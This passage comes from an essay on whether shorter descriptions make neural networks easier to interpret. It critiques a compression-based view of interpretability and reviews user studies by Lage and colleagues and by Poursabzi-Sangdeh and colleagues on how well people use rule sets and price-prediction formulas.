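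This would be a circular argument that short descriptions are understandable, because it assumes a code in which they are. Gauderis and colleagues correctly say that none of their formal results depend on the conjecture being true. They add that if a network has no simpler interpretation, the search for a compressive refinement will fail, which reveals the problem. But this holds only if descriptions that are shorter in the code are also easier to interpret. If the code gives sparse diagrams shorter descriptions but readers don't find them easier to follow, the search can succeed without helping anyone understand the network.

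Evidence from outside the code can break this circularity. We could use one group of readers to decide which representations get short descriptions, then hold the code fixed and test whether a second group finds shorter descriptions of new networks easier to use. If they do, description length has predicted ease of use for readers and networks that played no part in designing the code. Without such a test, calling an explanation "shorter in a human-friendly code" means little more than that we think people will find it easier.

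Simple boxes are also in tension with simple wiring, because splitting a box into smaller ones makes the diagram larger. To show that diagrams need not become unmanageable, Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function can be broken down into simple functions of a few variables each, whose number grows only polynomially. This rules out exponential growth, but a diagram could still have a million boxes, far too many for anyone to read, even if the alternatives are longer.

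### Whether readers do better with shorter explanations

How easy an explanation is to use depends on the reader's tools. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) gives an example from ancient astronomy. By Ptolemy's time, astronomers had known about sun-centred models for centuries. But their computational tools made an Earth-centred model efficient for their purposes, even though a sun-centred one was simpler. Endress argues that a psychological notion of simplicity must likewise take into account the mind's computational machinery.

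*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2007 paper by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo for the finding that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. But an explanation with fewer causes can take more bits to state. One cause with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while two independent causes with a probability of 1 in 10 each take 6.6 bits together. People can also prefer an explanation without being better able to use it.

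Lage and colleagues tested directly how well people could use explanations, in six online experiments with 150 recruits each. They excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over an answer, which left 367 of the 900. Participants saw rules, supposedly from a machine learning system, that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. A rule might list certain foods for an alien if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it.

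The rule sets varied in the number and length of their lines, in whether they defined new concepts (such as a named combination of conditions) or spelled them out each time, and in how often they mentioned the same condition. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicines (seconds) | Meals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 (not significant) |
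| One more item in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |

(The paper's text reports the effects of length as significant only for meals, but the p-values in its table show the reverse.)

People took longer with longer rule sets, as the compression view would predict, but the kind of complexity mattered more than the amount. Going from two lines to ten added about as much time as one or two extra concepts. Lage and colleagues had expected names for repeated patterns to save time, but the names added 8 to 13 seconds per question. This result is the most awkward for the compression view, because naming a repeated pattern and reusing the name is a basic way to compress a text.

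But this was a hard test for named concepts. Each name appeared only twice after its definition, and every question was about a new alien, so people had little chance to get used to a concept. Familiarity probably matters, just as the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA only for someone who knows the three agencies. Lage and colleagues also cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that intermediate concepts people could recognise sometimes made a program faster to follow.

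None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. Their experiments show which explanations are quicker to apply, but not which ones leave people with fewer false beliefs. Other studies they cite found that larger models are sometimes more interpretable, and that people needed complete explanations of a recommendation system to accurately understand how it worked.

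### Noticing a model's mistakes

People want explanations partly so that they can notice when a model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations help with this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or all eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same for nearly all of those apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

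The short formula added $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot, and a constant. People who saw it were clearly better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, everybody would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's prediction.

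The researchers also included apartments for which the model's prediction was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms added $1.05 million to its predicted price. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the excessive prediction than people who saw none, even though understanding the formula might be expected to help them spot the problem.

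| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | About half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

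Using fewer features in the formula had no strong effect on whether people corrected these errors. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with all eight features had the worst results on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in a formula distract people from the apartment. People who could predict the model's output may also have anchored on it when making their own estimates.

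The participants were laypeople working with one simple kind of model, and experts with more time might do better. The researchers could see from the formula that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. A short description can therefore help somebody looking for a model's weaknesses and hinder somebody using the model for another purpose. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added two sentences about the unusual number of bathrooms to the display, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared.
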